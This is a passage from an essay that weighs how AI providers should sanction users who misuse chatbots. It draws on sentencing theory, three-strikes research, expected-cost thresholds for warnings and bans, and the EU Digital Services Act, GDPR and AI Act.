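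Von Hirsch gives a criminal record a limited role in sentencing. He thinks first offenders deserve a modest discount, which shrinks and then disappears if they offend again. He also accepts that desert is a better guide to how penalties should rank against each other than to how severe each should be. It implies that a robber should get a longer sentence than a shoplifter, but it doesn't determine whether the robber should get two years or three.

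The criminologist Norval Morris used that uncertainty in his theory of limiting retributivism, in which what an offender deserves sets an upper and a lower limit on punishment, and a judge may consider risk between them. If one phishing request deserves anything from a warning to a month's suspension, the provider could warn a low-risk user and suspend a high-risk one for up to a month, but could ban neither. According to *Punishment Purposes*, most American states with sentencing guidelines use a version of this approach, and Frase (2003), in *Limiting Retributivism*, calls it the consensus model of punishment. Von Hirsch objects that it still allows very different penalties for similar crimes.

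Advocates of selective incapacitation go further and would give the longest sentences to the people predicted to commit the most crimes. This should prevent more crime for each year of imprisonment, if the predictions are good. Von Hirsch's 1985 book *Past or Future Crimes* reviews research on career criminals and finds serious limits to predicting who will commit grave offences. There is also a moral objection to punishing people for crimes they have not committed.

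Lacey and Pickard (2015), in *The Chimera of Proportionality*, also criticize von Hirsch's theory, doubting that proportionality can limit punishment by itself. A system that doubled every sentence would still rank crimes correctly. Von Hirsch answers that very harsh penalties only threaten people and no longer appeal to their sense of right and wrong. An AI provider could likewise rank its sanctions correctly but make them all too harsh, for example with a one-month ban for rudeness and a lifetime ban for fraud.

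### What three-strikes laws achieved

California's three-strikes law of 1994 sets fixed penalties based on a person's criminal record, much as a platform's strike system does. Someone with one serious or violent conviction gets double the usual sentence for a new felony, and a third strike brings at least 25 years to life, according to California Policy Lab's *Report Provides In-Depth Look at Three-Strikes Law in California* (2022). Until voters narrowed the law in 2012, any felony could count as the third strike. In 2022, 36 per cent of the state's prisoners were serving longer sentences because of the law, Davis Vanguard reported.

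Researchers disagree about whether California's three-strikes law reduced crime. Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, compared people convicted of an offence that counts as a strike with people tried for one but convicted of a lesser offence. They estimated that the law cut felony arrests among people with two strikes by 17 to 20 per cent. The sociologist Robert Nash Parker found that crime had fallen at about the same rate for 20 years in states with and without such laws (Miller, 2012, *California's three-strikes law not successful as crime deterrent, study finds*).

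Both findings could be right, because people with two strikes are a small share of the population, and a fall of a fifth in their arrests might barely change a state's crime rate. Roodman reviewed research on several kinds of tougher sentence, reproduced some of the studies, and concluded that the research mostly showed little deterrence at current levels of punishment.

Severe penalties for lesser offenses may encourage worse ones. Iyengar (2007) cites a comparison of states by Marvell and Moody, who found that three-strikes laws had little effect on overall crime but were associated with a significant increase in murders. A person who already faces life in prison for a lesser crime has less to lose by killing a witness. Similarly, if a provider permanently bans users for any violation, the threat of a ban gives someone who has committed a minor violation no reason to avoid a major one.

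Long sentences also keep people in prison after they would have stopped offending. California has released many older prisoners early, and those who had served long sentences had very low reoffending rates, according to California Policy Lab's *New Research on People Released from Prison*. Courts may have chosen the safest prisoners to release, but the result fits the general finding that people offend less as they age.

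Permanent bans probably have the same fault. Suppose a provider bans 100 real misusers, and each year 40 per cent of those still inclined to misuse the service lose interest. About 22 would still be inclined to misuse it after three years, and about eight after five. The ban would then be excluding 92 people who had lost interest in order to stop the remaining eight, who are probably the most likely to have opened another account.

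### Is a ban a punishment?

By von Hirsch's test, theories of punishment apply to a company's ban if the ban expresses blame. An email that accuses a security researcher of "Cyber Abuse" expresses blame, even though no court has heard the case. Closing an account because the user lives in an unsupported country doesn't, so in that case the company could reply that it is only choosing its customers.

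A ban can be unreasonable even if we call it a refusal of service. Von Hirsch distinguishes proportionality in sentencing, which concerns the past offence, from proportionality in human rights law, which is forward-looking and requires a measure's aim to be important enough to justify the burden. A ban that expresses no blame can still fail the human rights test if it burdens the user heavily and prevents very little misuse.

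The burden of a ban grows as people come to depend on these tools. *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) describes ChatGPT as mainly a working environment, used every day for writing, analysis and organising information. A banned user can lose years of notes along with the software. A programmer whose clients expect work at the speed AI allows may lose income too. Switching to a rival service reduces the harm, but users would lose that option if companies enforced each other's bans. A ban would then be closer to losing a professional licence, which a regulator would normally take away only after a hearing.

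### How sure should a provider be?

A provider can work out how certain it needs to be by comparing the harm of its two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a misuser, c the cost of sanctioning an innocent user, and b the cost of missing a misuser. If the provider imposes the sanction, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × b. It should act when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to:

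p > c ÷ (b + c)

The table uses invented losses for four sanctions and two kinds of misuse. Only their ratio matters, so the units are arbitrary.

| Sanction | Cost to an innocent user | Act above, if a missed misuser costs 20 | Act above, if a missed misuser costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Loss of one feature | 5 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Month's suspension | 10 | 33% | 1% |
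| Ban | 50 | 71% | 5% |

In the earlier example of a million accounts, a flagged account had a 31 per cent chance of misuse, and a reviewer's confirmation raised it to 80 per cent. If the harm of missing a misuser is set at 20, and provided the scores are calibrated, the provider could warn the user or withdraw a feature based on the flag alone, but should wait for the reviewer's confirmation before banning anyone.

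The formula holds only if the sanction prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a share e, the threshold becomes c ÷ (e × b + c). Facebook's deletions and warnings cut repeat violations roughly in half, and with e at 0.5 the threshold for a warning rises from 5 to 9 per cent. If a ban reduces misuse by only 30 per cent, because users return unnoticed or go elsewhere, its threshold rises from 71 to 89 per cent.

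A provider should also compare sanctions with each other, because a ban is very hard to defend when a narrower restriction works almost as well. Suppose a misuser would do 20 units of harm, and that withdrawing one feature would prevent 80 per cent of it while a ban would prevent 90 per cent. The ban prevents two more units of harm if the user is a misuser, but does 45 more units of harm to the user if they are innocent. The provider should therefore choose the ban only if it is at least about 96 per cent sure that the user is a misuser (45 ÷ 47).

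These thresholds leave out what a guilty user loses. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proposed a rule for courts that includes this loss, because it counts the harm of detention to everyone detained. Under that rule the threshold is c ÷ b. If the harm of a ban is 50 and the harm of missing a misuser is 20, the threshold is 2.5, so no degree of certainty would justify a ban. People who think a fraudster has no claim to the service can ignore the guilty user's loss, but anyone who agrees with von Hirsch that offenders should suffer only what they deserve has to count it.

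### When the possible harm is enormous

The more severe the predicted harm, the lower the probability needed to justify each sanction. If missing someone who is planning a massacre counts as a harm of 1,000,000 on the same scale, the provider should ban anyone with more than a one in 20,000 chance of planning one. Each user flagged by the very accurate violence detector imagined earlier had about a one in 1,000 chance, so the provider would ban all 100,000 of them, even though almost all would be innocent.

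The conclusion changes once the provider considers what a ban would prevent. If the odds that a user will attack are one in 1,000, a ban is worthwhile only if it stops at least one in 20 of the attacks, and there is no evidence that bans stop any shootings. Refusing to help someone make a pathogen is more likely to prevent an attack, because the person may be unable to make it without that help. A provider can therefore defend early, drastic action over biological weapons more easily than over messages about guns.

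This reasoning is easy to abuse because nobody can measure b for a disaster that has not happened. Anyone who wants to ban a group of users can name a harm large enough to justify the ban. The provider's incentives also favor banning, just as they favor referring users to the police.

An auditor could check for this by working backwards from a provider's bans. Suppose the harm of banning an innocent user is set at 50. A provider that bans accounts with a 10 per cent chance of misuse is then acting as if each missed misuser does at least 450 of harm. If it bans novelists with a 2 per cent chance, the figure is 2,450. If a provider had to set and publish these values in advance for each kind of misuse, it could not raise them to suit a particular case. It could also adopt a ceiling of the kind Morris proposed, so that nobody loses an account on a prediction alone, however bad the predicted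 harm.

Severe harm is a better argument for actions that barely affect innocent users than for bans. A one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe justifies having a person read the conversation the same day, or pausing help with one dangerous subject until that person has read it.

### Designing milder and fairer sanctions

Narrow restrictions work best when they target the conduct that prompted them. If a provider tightens the cybersecurity filters on one account, a novelist flagged by mistake will not notice the change, though a fraudster would lose a tool. Professionals can regain the feature through vetted access by showing who they are. The provider should still tell users about the restriction so that they can challenge a mistake.

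Strikes should expire because risk falls with time. Suppose a user has a 40 per cent chance of further misuse after a violation, and the chance halves with every three months that pass without another violation. After three months it is 20 per cent, the threshold in the table for withdrawing a feature, so the provider should restore the feature. After nine months it is 5 per cent, and even a warning would be hard to justify. Strikes for serious violations should last longer, because otherwise a user could commit one every ten months and never build up a record.

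A provider gets no evidence that a user has improved while their account is banned, so it could let people return after a fixed time with tighter limits and closer monitoring. This would be too risky for people who had sought help with mass killing, but reasonable for somebody banned at 19 for writing spam.

A useful notice would identify the rule and the conversation behind the ban, and state whether software made the decision. It could quote the user's words without revealing how many flags led to the ban. An appeal should go to a person who did not make the original decision. For somebody who needs the account for work, a quick answer matters almost as much as a correct one.

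Letting banned users export their data makes a mistaken ban less harmful. If lost work accounts for half of the ban's harm of 50, an export reduces the harm to 25 and the threshold for banning from 71 to 56 per cent. Anthropic's restrictions on such exports make sense for weapon-building instructions, but not for the same user's tax records.

### Where European law applies

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires many of these safeguards, but different articles apply to different kinds of service. Four rules in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022) matter to a banned user.

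| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services | Enforce the terms of use proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights |
| 17 | Hosting services, which store information at users' request | Give clear, specific reasons for suspending or closing an account, and disclose any use of automation |
| 20 | Online platforms, which also spread that information to the public | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and never decide them by automated means alone |
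| 23 | Online platforms | Suspend users who often post clearly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period |

Under Article 23, a platform must consider the number of violations, their share of everything the user posted, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention. Considering both the number and the share avoids the weaknesses of using either alone. Article 17 exempts deceptive bulk advertising, so providers need not write to every spam account.

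Nobody has settled which of these categories a chatbot belongs to. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts at their implicit request, since users expect to be able to continue a conversation later. They cite Hacker and colleagues, who object that the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this objection for the answers but not for the prompts, which are usually what gets a user banned.

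Even on their reading, private prompts do not make ChatGPT an online platform, because it does not spread them to the public. Public custom versions of ChatGPT do count as one. Someone banned for a private conversation would therefore be entitled to reasons under Article 17, but perhaps not to a human decision on appeal under Article 20, while someone banned for publishing a custom chatbot would be entitled to both.

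On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, such as assessing risks to users' rights. But Articles 20 and 23 cover platforms, so being a search engine does not make them apply. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its audience there, and that the status of the chat function remains open. They suggest the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway.

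OpenAI includes ChatGPT in its report under the Act and states that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, while Anthropic reports only on "some aspects" of Claude.ai. If a court decided that chatbots are hosting services, Article 18 would also require their providers to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life, including one that is likely to happen. EU law would then impose on them a reporting duty that Canada's bill leaves out.

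Users have begun to win cases against platforms that clearly fall under the Act. X's software flagged a post by Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, under its child abuse policy, and X hid his account without telling him, according to Pinsent Masons. He learned of this when other people could not find him on the platform. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court awarded him damages. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first ruling on the duty to give reasons for such a restriction.

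### Automated decisions and risk scores

Mekić also won under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which applies however a service is classified. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court ordered X to explain the factors behind its automated decision, with a penalty of €4,000 a day for not complying, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the court ordered X to give a user extensive access to personal data in a dispute over a temporary automated restriction.

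Having a person make the final decision does not necessarily exempt a provider from Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision even if another organisation takes the final step. If reviewers almost always follow a misuse score, the same argument could apply to a ban. The user would still have to show that the ban affected them significantly, which is easier for a programmer who lost their livelihood than for someone who used the chatbot for recipes.

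Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that they would no longer treat the decisions Article 22 covers as prohibited with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states dropped that change. In July 2026, however, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) described the GDPR proposals as still under negotiation.

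The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban mainly concerns law enforcement, and private companies that act for it or have a legal duty to make such predictions. The Act allows systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime. Companies may also profile customers to protect their own business if they aren't trying to predict a specific crime, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). An ordinary misuse score is therefore probably legal. A score that identifies likely murderers for the police is closer to what the Act bans, though the fact that reviewers read what the person wrote would count in its favor.

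The AI Act's ban on social scoring may matter more. It covers private companies that score people on their behaviour over time and then treat them in a way disproportionate to that behaviour. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists "behaviour when using certain services" as an example of social behaviour and states that the score need not be the only cause of the treatment, so human review is not a complete defence. A provider can still score accounts for a specific, legitimate purpose, but banning people for life over trivial violations would be a legal risk.

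American courts have dealt with risk scores mainly in sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a judge had violated his right to due process by relying on a COMPAS score whose formula he could not examine. According to ProPublica, the judge had said COMPAS identified Loomis as a high risk to the community. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge because independent factors supported the judge's conclusion and the score had not been decisive. *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), from the Wisconsin State Public Defender, reports that all seven justices agreed courts could use COMPAS with certain cautions, and that its developer had not designed it for sentencing.

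*Loomis* binds Wisconsin courts, not AI companies, but a provider that promised to use scores only alongside other evidence would have the same difficulty proving that it had done so. A judge or reviewer who has seen a high score can usually find other reasons to agree with it. The provider could test its reviewers by hiding the score in a random sample of cases and comparing how often they ban accounts with and without it.
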